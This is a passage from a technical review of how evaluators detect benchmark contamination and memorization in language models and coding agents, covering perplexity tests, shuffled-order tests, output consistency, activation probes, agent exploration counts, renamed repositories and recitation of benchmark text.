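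These averages hide a large difference between kinds of text. The methods that worked at all averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, but 0.59 on Python code and 0.64 on Java. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the pattern. Perplexity can therefore be informative about some math benchmarks and nearly useless for software, even with the same model. Mismatched controls still distort the results, and can do so in either direction. On web pages about mathematics, they raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of a closely related method by 0.31. Papers on new methods, such as *Gap-K%* (2026), nevertheless report results on WikiMIA as well as the Pile.

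The third study comes closest to measuring the effect of one exposure. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the smallest OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents, inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

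Seeing an arXiv paper once lowered the model's perplexity on it by about 2%. But perplexity on arXiv papers left out of the training data also fell, by about 4%, because the model had trained on similar papers. Familiarity with the field had a larger effect than familiarity with the paper. Similarly, knowing Django helps a model with Django bugs it has never seen.

Even with the official model as a nearly perfect reference, the pre-planned test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks of which the model had seen 100, such a test would correctly flag about four tasks, miss the other 96, and wrongly flag about four that the model had not seen. A flag would raise the probability that the model had seen a task from 20% to about 49%. Methods without a reference did hardly better than chance.

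Repetition makes detection much easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers several times, the test began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. Popular bug fixes may well have that many copies on the web. Pooling documents also helps. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents many documents together. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. With an easily available reference, the checkpoint from before the insertions, they needed 87. An evaluator may therefore be able to establish that a model trained on a benchmark without knowing which of its successes to discount.

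### The order of the tasks

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests a whole benchmark without a reference model or unseen controls. The test relies on the fixed order in which a benchmark file lists its tasks. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file may have learned which task follows which.

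The tester computes the log probability of the tasks in their published order and again after each of m random shuffles. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. This is a valid p-value, so a clean model would produce a result this extreme at most 1% of the time. None of the other measures has this guarantee. Very small p-values would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into groups of neighboring tasks, measure how much more probable the published order is than the average shuffle in each group, and apply a standard t-test to the differences.

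They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. When the training data contained ten or more copies of a set, p was below one in ten billion. The test detected nothing with a single copy and became fairly reliable at around four. They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks. The one striking result was p = 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline across nearly 40 tests.

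The guarantee holds only if the order is arbitrary. If a benchmark sorts its tasks by project or by date, a model that never saw the benchmark may also assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the test files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, had this kind of problem.

The test also detects only training on the dataset as a file. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that it misses paraphrases, other file formats and tasks that reach the model one at a time. This is a serious limitation for SWE-bench, since a model can learn each fix from the Django project's public history without ever seeing the benchmark's list. A significant result would be good evidence that the file was in the training data, but a non-significant one is very little evidence about whether the model has seen the fixes.

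### Near-identical outputs

Some methods need only a model's output text. Dong and colleagues introduced CDD (contamination detection via output distribution) in 2024, based on the idea that a model that has memorized an answer will keep giving it even when the sampling is random. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) describes the steps. The tester generates one answer by always taking the most probable token, generates 50 more with some randomness, and counts how many single-token changes would turn each random answer into the first one. An answer is close if this count is at most 5% of the length of the longest answer, which is five changes for 100 tokens. The share of close answers is called the peakedness. The original cutoff was 0.01, so one close answer out of 50 was enough to flag the task.

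CDD had worked well on models with 7 billion parameters. Sela trained three models with 70 to 410 million parameters on math and programming problems, then tried CDD on them. For the largest model, CDD did better than chance in 7 of 27 conditions, and perplexity did in 26. When training covered the grade-school math problems ten times but adjusted only about 0.2% of the model's parameters, CDD classified 51% of the problems correctly and perplexity classified 78%. When training adjusted all the parameters, CDD classified 96% correctly. When training covered each problem only once, CDD was at chance in every condition.

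The models in the first case had learned from the problems without memorizing them word for word. They still wrote a different answer each time, so CDD had nothing to detect. These models are tiny by current standards, but Shi, Xiang and colleagues also found CDD close to chance on OLMo 2, with an average AUC of 0.52 for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

CDD is likely to give false positives when a bug has one obvious repair. If that repair is five lines long, a strong model will write nearly the same code 50 times out of 50, whether or not it remembers the repair. CDD measures how consistent the model's answers are, and either skill or memorization can make them consistent.

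### After reinforcement learning

Most agents run on models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This training can hide earlier contamination. According to Anand's summary in *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Han Wang and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that a brief round of reinforcement learning concealed contamination from an earlier stage in which the model had learned from worked examples. When they took models that already reasoned at length and contaminated them by training on written-out reasoning, detection was near chance from the start.

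Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase the trace, though. Banaei and colleagues put both their models through OLMo 2's complete official post-training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect on the inserted documents remained. Their test was much more favorable to detection, because they had a near-perfect reference and averaged over thousands of documents, and because the later training did not target those documents. An outside evaluator with one finished model and no reference is in a situation closer to the one Wang and colleagues describe.

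### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) might show contamination even when its output no longer does. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to use these numbers to tell seen texts from unseen ones. Braun reviews an earlier probe that reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA. On the deliberately contaminated models of Oren and colleagues, it reached only 0.54 with one copy of the questions in the training data and 0.52 with two. Both groups of questions in that test come from the same dataset, so the higher score on WikiMIA probably again reflects the difference between old and new articles.

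Braun also points out that a probe that reads the activations after the model has seen the answer can pick up whether the model represents the answer as correct. The probe then separates the tasks the model can solve from those it can't, and may mislabel skill as contamination. Braun's protocol therefore reads the activations before the answer appears. It measures how well the probe performs at each layer and subtracts the pattern that appears when the probe separates two groups of unseen texts.

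This worked in simulations but not on real models. The only significant result had p = 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction. The protocol also failed to detect contamination in the models of Oren and colleagues, where it was certainly present. So far, probing has provided a useful warning about how to design such tests but has not produced a working detector.

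### Familiarity and scores in agent tasks

Even a reliable sign of familiarity would not show that an agent used what it remembered. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorized benchmark items without getting better at answering them. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI tested this directly for agents in MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where participants discuss their approaches in public. They measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the competition's main page and popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and the agent's scores. They also rewrote the competition descriptions to disguise where they came from, and the agent did about as well as before.

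Average token probability has the same weakness as perplexity. Any good model will assign high probability to a discussion in plain, conventional English, even if it never saw the discussion in training, and this noise could hide a real correlation. The disguise test avoids this problem because it doesn't use token probabilities, but an agent can sometimes recognize a disguised competition by its data. Both results are for GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A stronger model may remember more of the discussions and make better use of them.

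### Models that reveal no probabilities

Many developers don't give outsiders token probabilities, which rules out computing perplexity, Min-K% and the order test directly. An evaluator can in principle estimate the probabilities by sampling. A model that samples from its own probabilities will write a particular text of N tokens with probability PPL^(−N). At a perplexity of 1.13, a 20-token fix would appear word for word in about 9% of samples, and a 50-token fix in about one in 450. At a perplexity of 2, even the 20-token fix would appear only about once in a million samples. Sampling can therefore confirm very low perplexity on short code, but it can't measure moderate perplexity or handle a long patch.

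Prompts that name the benchmark and ask for its text did no better than chance in the tests by Shi, Xiang and colleagues. Comparing several models on the same task is more promising. Anand had seven models complete math problems from their opening words, and counted a match as evidence only if models from other families produced nothing similar. This reduced the share of suspicious problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for one 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for a model from the Olmo 3 family. The other families serve as a reference model, but the comparison doesn't require probabilities. It filters out continuations that any good model could guess, but also anything that all the families have memorized, which could include a well-known Django fix.

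## Agents that solve tasks without exploring

If an agent opens the right file with its first action and repairs it with its second, it either needed very little information or already had it. A lack of exploration is therefore a possible sign of memorization, and evaluators can check for it by reading the agent's trajectories, even if they can't see the model's token probabilities.

### Measuring exploration

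The simplest way to measure exploration is to count the agent's actions by type. Chen and colleagues sorted actions into navigating, searching, reading, probing (running a small piece of code to see how the repository behaves), editing and testing, and treated the first four as exploration. An evaluator can also count the steps before the first edit, but this count omits any later steps the agent takes to check its fix.

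Both counts depend on how an agent divides its work into actions. One command can search a folder and print three files, and a short script can scroll through a file a hundred times. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026), a study of security agents, dealt with such loops by counting each type of tool at most once per step.

A low count shows that the agent explored little, but the agent may still have needed what it found. An evaluator can test this by withholding the files, the tools or the web and checking whether the model still succeeds. A model that names the faulty file without seeing the repository must have either worked it out from the issue text and its general knowledge or remembered it.

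### Naming the faulty file from the issue text

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) ran this test on ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o to o3 and Claude 4 Opus, all now far behind the frontier. Each model received the project's name and the issue's text, and had to name one file to repair. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the reference solution changes. The researchers also ran the test on issues outside the benchmark. The averages below are across the ten models.

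| Source of the issues | Number | Range | Average | Average when the issue doesn't give the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56% | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues found the 76% suspicious because the prompt didn't seem to contain enough information to find the file. But the models also named the right file for half of the newer issues. A few of these may have been in the training data of the newest models. That is unlikely for GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, about when SWE-bench appeared. Its two versions still named the right file for 47% and 48% of the newer issues. So a model can often name the right file for an issue that wasn't in its training data.

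If a model always names the right file for tasks it has memorized and does so half the time otherwise, an average of 67% means it has memorized about a third of the tasks. This estimate assumes that memorization explains the whole gap between 67% and 50%. The clear descriptions that helped reviewers pick the Verified tasks explain little of the gap, because accuracy was almost as high on the other SWE-bench tasks. Changes in the projects may explain more. Developers move and rename files, so a model that learned a project's layout from older code will do worse on newer issues even if it never memorized a fix.

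Liang and colleagues also concluded that the models knew SWE-bench's projects better than other popular ones. Their averages don't support this. The models had an advantage on the older tasks, but newer issues from the same projects were no easier for them than issues from elsewhere.

In a second test, the researchers removed the functions that the reference solution changes and asked the models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also occurred in the reference. Claude 4 Opus's overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other projects. o3-mini's overlap on SWE-bench Verified was only 3.6%, although it had named the right file for 68% of those tasks, more than GPT-4.1 did. Differences in how models write code also affect the overlap, but finding the file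 is clearly poor evidence that a model remembers the fix.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, varied how much the model could see. They gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet either the issue alone or the issue with a list of all file paths in the project, but never the contents of the files. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from which they took 500 issues in five other well-known projects, and with two recent sets from SWE-rebench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were typical:

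| Issues | Issue only: all files found | Issue only: at least one found | With file list: all found | With file list: at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

In the first column, which requires finding all the files a fix changes, the score on SWE-bench Verified is about five times as high as on BeetleBox. Much of that gap comes from the size of the fixes. When a fix changes only one file, finding all the files is the same as finding at least one. These two scores differ by 31 points on BeetleBox, so at least 31% of its fixes must change several files. On SWE-bench Verified they differ by only 8 points. Counting any correct file reduces the gap to less than a factor of two,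 which is still large.

In the last column, where the model could see the file paths, it did slightly better on the issues from January 2025, which are later than its training cutoff, than on SWE-bench Verified. It found a correct file for 87% of these January issues without opening any files, although Prathifkumar and colleagues had designed the test so that nobody should be able to solve it by reasoning. Compared with SWE-bench Verified, it still scored 10 points lower on the September issues and 15 points lower on BeetleBox. A large part of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably came from knowing file names, which the list of paths supplied for the other projects.

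### Hiding what the agent might recognize

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach in their study of 2026. They let the agent see the whole repository but changed how it looked. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes changes at four levels:

- Level 1 rewrites the issue. One language model rewords it, a second checks that nothing essential is missing, and a person reviews the result.
- Level 2 renames the project's own folders, files, classes and functions. It replaces each word consistently, so if Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too.
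- Level 3 shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as the code allows.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way.

At Level 2 the files stay unchanged, and a translation program shows the agent the new names and converts the names in its commands back to the real ones. For Levels 3 and 4, the researchers kept a changed repository only if it still passed the tests it had passed before and still failed the tests for the bug. To save computing time, they applied these two levels only to the files or code that the reference solution touches. They made three versions of each task and averaged the results.

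Before changing anything, the researchers had run the recall test described earlier. It found some leakage in more than 65% of tasks and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. They did not repeat the test on newer tasks. Liang and colleagues' models could often name the right file for issues they had never seen, so the 65% figure could be high even for a model with no memory of the benchmark.

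The agents then worked on the tasks in the original repositories and with all four levels of change:

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, changed | Actions, original | Actions, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Gemini's drop of 14.4 points isn't directly comparable with the other drops, which range from 6.0 to 11.2 points, because Gemini worked only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

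Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the scores of the other three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which was the entire drop for DeepSeek. Shuffling the code and rewriting it each lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points but didn't lower the scores of the two GPT models.

Exploration accounted for 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched more, while DeepSeek also ran many more small probes. These percentages are consistent with the agents no longer knowing where to find things, but they need to be compared with the share of actions the agents spend exploring in a normal repository. If that share is already about four fifths, the changes only made the whole task longer.

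The agent fixed the Django display bug with the same patch both times, but it took 37 actions originally and 217 after the changes. The folder it had searched in the original, django/db/models, was now called storage_engine/object_models, and the generated function rendered a "label" instead of getting a "display". The agent listed the Python files and searched both the source code and the tests before it found the right place. It then read the surrounding code, tests and configuration files and set up a small reproduction of the bug. A good part of the added effort therefore went into making sure that it had found the right code.

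The agents were limited to 250 actions per task, and this run came close. DeepSeek averaged 100 actions in the changed repositories, so some of its runs probably reached the limit. An agent that failed this way needed more actions without its familiar cues, which is different from being unable to solve the task without them.

### Misleading names

The renamed repository may be harder even for an agent with no memory of Django. A programmer new to Django can guess that a QuerySet holds the results of a database query, but the replacement name, LedgerSuite, suggests accounting. SchrodingerRepo limits this problem by using the same new names in the issue, so an agent can still search for a function that the issue mentions. This helps less when the issue only describes what goes wrong and the agent has to guess which file is involved.

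Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes make tasks harder in themselves. They used 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tried. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the changes and the same number without them, so they concluded that the changes don't make tasks harder.

This result is weak evidence because it rests on only 19 successes. The same model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The tasks the model solved were probably also the easiest, where names matter least.

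The action counts are better evidence. The changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. Misleading names should have slowed the agent on both, so most of the extra exploration on SWE-bench Verified probably came from losing something familiar. But the model failed more than four fifths of the new tasks, so the counts there mostly come from failed runs. The projects also differ, and names matter less in a small project where the agent can look through all the files.

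Even if the agents did lose something familiar, it may not have been the memory of a fix. Among the new tasks, the number of actions rose more in long-established, widely used projects, even though the models could not have seen those fixes. The changes also affected a different task, answering 144 questions about how the code of three other projects works, which involves no bug fix that the models could have memorized. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 points. DeepSeek's hardly changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it took 43% more actions.

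Both results suggest that the agents lost general familiarity with the code, useful names, or both. To separate these from memory of particular fixes, an evaluator could rename Django and then give the agent both old bugs and bugs from after its training cutoff. Familiarity and informative names would help equally with both groups, so only the additional drop on the old bugs would be evidence that the agent had remembered their fixes.

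### Search questions without a search

Exploration is simpler to remove in web search, because the evaluator can switch off the search tools. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web. With its tools and reasoning mode on, Claude Mythos Preview answered 86.9% correctly. Anthropic knew that some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data, so it also tested the model with both switched off. The model still answered 24.0% correctly.

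The model worked out some of these answers instead of recalling them from the benchmark. In some transcripts longer than 5,000 tokens, it went systematically through possible answers using what it had learned in training. Suppose a question asks for a chemist who was born in a certain town, changed careers twice and shares a surname with an Olympic rower. A model that has learned thousands of biographies can list chemists from that town and check each one against the other clues. This is still exploration, though of the model's own knowledge instead of the web, and the same method would work on a new question.

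Among transcripts of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization. The true share may be lower, because a model can do a fair amount of deduction in 5,000 tokens. It could also be higher, since a long transcript can end in a remembered answer. The longer transcripts must have been correct more often than the short ones to raise the overall share of correct answers to 24.0%. Even if all of them were correct, they would have to make up at least a tenth of the total.

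If the model did remember the answers to 15.1% of the questions, those questions would account for a little over a sixth of its successes with tools. Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per question with tools, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million and scored slightly lower, at 83.7%. Most of this difference in token use must have a cause other than memorization, probably more efficient searching, though an evaluator who measured exploration in tokens might suspect that Mythos Preview knew the answers. Answering 15% of the questions instantly would reduce token use by only about 15%, and Mythos Preview used 80% fewer tokens.

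### Ordinary reasons for exploring little

Agents often skip exploring because the issue already shows where to look. Liang and colleagues found that 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain the path of a file to repair, either directly or in an import statement. In one example, a user reports that a class in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, rejects one of its options. The user's sample code imports the class from a module called linear_model, so anyone who knows how Python projects are organized would look for a folder of that name. Such clues explain many cases in which an agent goes straight to the right file. They don't explain why scores are higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer issues and the issues from other projects, because about as many of those contain the path.

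Issues can also suggest the fix itself. Some researchers call this a solution leak, but Brand and Denain disagree, because many real projects ask users to suggest a fix when they report a bug. An agent that follows the suggestion needs to explore very little.

Many of the tasks are also small. Brand and Denain give the reviewers' estimates of how long each would take an experienced engineer who knows the codebase:

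| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the bugs in the shortest category, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. It isn't known how well the engineers knew the code, and learning your way around an unfamiliar project can take much longer than changing five lines. Familiarity with Django therefore helps a model on every Django bug, including new ones.

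Agents also differ in working style. In the original repositories, DeepSeek took about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini on the same 500 tasks. DeepSeek solved the most tasks of the three models that worked on all 500, and GPT-5.4-mini, which explored least, had a solve rate 26 percentage points lower. This suggests that exploring little is not mainly a sign that a model remembered the solutions. If it were, the models that explored least should have done best.

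A long trajectory doesn't rule out memorization either. DeepSeek explored the original repositories extensively, yet it needed more than twice as many actions once the names changed, so it had been relying on something familiar. Training may also teach an agent to list files and run tests before every edit, and the agent could keep doing so on tasks where it remembers the fix. An evaluator who looked only for missing exploration would not catch the memorization.

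### Skipping a required lookup

Some tasks include a step that seems necessary to solve them legitimately. In Storhaug and colleagues' study, agents had to decide whether a code change fixed a known security vulnerability, and their first step was to look up the vulnerability's official description. If an agent reached a verdict without looking it up, the researchers treated the agent as possibly relying on memory.

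On the harder of the two sets of code changes, Qwen3-235B never skipped the lookup in its successful runs, while Gemma 3 skipped it in 0.8% of its own and Llama 3.3 in 24%. Taken at face value, the last figure would mean that Llama had memorized the answers to almost a quarter of the cases it got right.

The researchers read these runs and found a simpler explanation for many of them. The code change affected only documentation or was obviously irrelevant, so the agent could reject it without knowing anything about the vulnerability. For example, one candidate repair for a vulnerability in the PyTorch Lightning library corrects a typo in a help page. Most candidates in such a test are not the right repair, so an agent that rejects one without looking anything up will usually be correct. Qwen, which always did the lookup, had the best balance of missed repairs and false alarms.

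This check therefore requires reading the runs. A skipped lookup would be much stronger evidence of memory if the agent had accepted a change and explained how it fixed a vulnerability whose description it had never opened.

### Fast answers in exams

Exam organizers face a similar problem when candidates have seen the questions in advance. These candidates tend to answer quickly and correctly, but so do good candidates, and everybody answers some questions quickly. Van der Linden and Guo studied this problem in *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing* (2008), using data from the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs an entrance exam for business schools.

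Van der Linden and Guo separated the speed of the test taker from the time that each question requires. They used a lognormal model, which in its standard form is

log t = β − τ + ε,

where t is the time taken, β is the time demand of the question, τ is the speed of the person and ε is random variation with a normal distribution. The model predicts a short time when a fast person meets an easy question. An answer is suspicious only if it is much faster than β − τ predicts. In a second version, they combined this with a model of which questions the person should get right.

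People also answer unusually fast when they guess, often because they are running out of time, as Marianti, Fox and colleagues (2014) point out in *Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling*. Guesses are mostly wrong, so it helps to consider speed and correctness together.

Speed can also fail to reveal memory. Many online study participants had already seen a reasoning puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports that correct answers to it took hardly longer than the tempting wrong one, probably because some participants remembered the right answer and others the wrong one. When the puzzle asked for the price of the bat instead, people who answered with the price of the ball were much faster than the rest, which revealed that they were answering from memory.

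Exam researchers can also mix new questions with old ones, which benchmark evaluators usually can't do. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method by McLeod that compares a person's answers on the two kinds and updates the probability of cheating after each answer. On a test of 28 questions, 15 of which had leaked, it correctly flagged 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. These error rates are good, but they are for judging a person over a whole test, not for judging a single answer.

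### A fair baseline for agents

The same model works for agents if t is the number of steps before the first edit. The agent's speed τ accounts for its working style, including how much it does in each step. An evaluator can estimate τ from the agent's runs on unseen tasks.

The demand β of the task is harder to estimate. Exam researchers can estimate it from other people's answers to the same question, since most of them haven't seen it before. But other models were probably trained on the Django bugs, and if they have all memorized a fix, the task will look easy and none of them will look suspicious. The comparison should therefore use bugs from the same project that weren't in the models' training data and that are similar in the ways that affect exploration, such as whether the issue names the file and how many files the fix changes.

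Suppose an agent typically takes 12 steps before its first edit on recent Django bugs whose issues don't name a file, and the natural logarithm of this number has a standard deviation of 0.5. On an old bug of the same kind, it takes only 4 steps. Since log(4/12) is −1.10, this is 2.2 standard deviations below the typical value. The agent would be this fast on about 1.4% of bugs it had never seen, so a benchmark of 500 such tasks would include about seven runs this fast without any memorization. If the evaluator finds 40, most of them need an explanation other than chance, although the step counts don't show which ones.

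With this baseline, general knowledge of Django doesn't count against the agent, because it speeds up work on old and new bugs alike. The 37 actions in the Django display case also no longer seem remarkable by themselves, since that would be slightly fewer than usual for DeepSeek and more than three times as many as usual for GPT-5.4-mini.

Tests on newer issues, where they exist, limit how strongly a success can suggest memorization. The models that Liang and colleagues tested named the right file for half of the newer issues, so naming the right file for an old issue is at most twice as likely with memory as without it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the list of files, it found a correct one for 87% of the issues from January 2025. A success under those conditions is at most 1.15 times as likely with memory, so it is almost no evidence of memorization.

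## Reciting benchmark text and canary strings

An evaluator can also check for memorization by prompting a model to recite a benchmark. This requires only the model's written output, not token probabilities or a record of the agent's actions. If a model produces a long and unusual passage word for word, it almost certainly saw the passage in training. Short or ordinary passages are harder to interpret because a good model can guess them.

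### Completing a problem from its opening words

Partial-prompt completion is a widely used test in which the tester gives a model the first part of a problem as plain text and compares what the model writes next with the real ending. Anand audited this test with seven small open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and R1-Distill families. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training versions of Qwen2.5-Math on the output of a stronger model. Anand cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and had the models always choose the most probable next token.

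The stricter way to score the result is exact match, which requires the continuation to begin with the complete real ending. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a real ending of m words and a continuation of n words, its usual form is

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n).

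Anand shortened each continuation to the length of the real ending, so the score is the share of words that match in order. Anand flagged any problem that scored 0.75 or more. Suppose a problem ends with "what is the greatest possible value of x" and the model writes "what is the least possible value of y". Six of the eight words match, so the test flags the problem even though the model got the only two informative words wrong.

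The main benchmark in the audit was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a 60% prefix, the share of flagged problems depended heavily on how many words were left:

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

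For each of the seven models, about half to three quarters of the flags came from endings of at most eight words. These short matches may have been guesses, but imperfect memory could also produce this pattern, because a model that partly remembers a problem is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in 25 words than in eight.

Better evidence comes from problems the models could not have seen. Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. Only the 2026 contest came after all seven models. The 2025 contest came after the Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill models, but Qwen3 and Olmo 3 could have trained on it.

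Exact match flagged none of the 60 problems for any model at a 40% or 60% prefix, while ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% at 60%. At an 80% prefix, ROUGE-L flagged 13.1% and even exact match flagged 8.6%. On the 2026 problems alone, exact match flagged 6.2%, so exposure to the 2025 contest can't explain the result. AIME problems usually end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after an 80% prefix.

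With that prefix, Olmo 3 exactly matched 11.0% of the MATH-500 endings and 11.7% of the AIME endings, so its MATH-500 matches are almost no evidence of memorization. Qwen2.5-7B matched 25.4% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME, so about half of its MATH-500 rate needs another explanation.

The stock phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. But stock phrases accounted for only 21% of the flags at a 60% prefix when Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. Anand had predicted at least 30% before running the experiment. In most of the remaining short cases, the beginning of the problem probably determined the end, for example because the last words named a quantity that the problem had already defined.

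To exclude this kind of guess, Anand used the comparison described earlier, keeping a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families was below 0.5. Without this filter, the share of flagged MATH-500 problems for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.0% at a 40% prefix to 35.8% at 80%. With it, the share stayed between 9.8% and 12.0%. Guessing gets easier as the ending gets shorter, so the steady rate suggests the filter removed most of the guesses. No model outside the Qwen2.5 family exceeded 3.4% at any prefix length.

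The filter may be too strict for Qwen2.5. Four of the five models in its comparison group also descend from Qwen models. If their developers trained several of them on the same problems, the filter would discard some correct flags.

The test can also miss exposure. In an earlier study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. With prefixes of the same length, the R1-Distill model built on it was flagged on only 1.6% after filtering. The further training may have removed the model's ability to recite the problems but not whatever help exposure gave in solving them. Anand had no direct evidence that this help remained, so this is only a possible false negative.

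Anand also compared the test's flags for Olmo 3 with public training data. Olmo 3's training data had no searchable index, so Anand searched OLMo 2's data and DCLM-baseline, a collection of web text, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem. The test flagged one of the 28 problems whose passage was in the web collection, and 16 of the 163 whose passage was in neither. If the flags reflected exposure, the first group should have had the higher rate.

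Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60% of the text and endings of at least 15 words. Most software issues would meet this standard, since the average SWE-bench issue has 195 words and a 60% prefix would leave 78. But a model that recited those 78 words would only have shown that it had seen the bug report, not necessarily the fix.

### How long a passage has to be

Anand's use of unseen problems follows the general rule that a recited passage is evidence of memorization only if the model is much less likely to produce comparable passages it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this rule into a formal test.

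In one test, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters received 50 tokens from a passage and had to reproduce the next 10 or the next 50 exactly. The test used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024.

| Length to recite | Seen passages recited | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

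Guessing would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent recall of 10-token passages. The rate for supposedly unseen 50-token passages comes from a single match, which turned out to be text from the training data.

These rates give a likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier, for whether the model trained on a passage. A 10-token match has a ratio of about 4, which raises a 20% prior to 51%. A 50-token match has a ratio of at least 18, which raises the same prior to at least 82%. Failing to recite 50 tokens lowers the 20% prior only to 19.9%, because the model fails on more than 99% of the passages it has seen.

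The older and newer articles also cover different subjects, which distorted many of the perplexity tests. A model can complete a short phrase about a well-known event of 2021 from general knowledge, but not one about an event of 2024. The true baseline for 10 tokens may therefore be higher than 1.84%. General knowledge is much less likely to explain how a model reproduces 50 tokens word for word.

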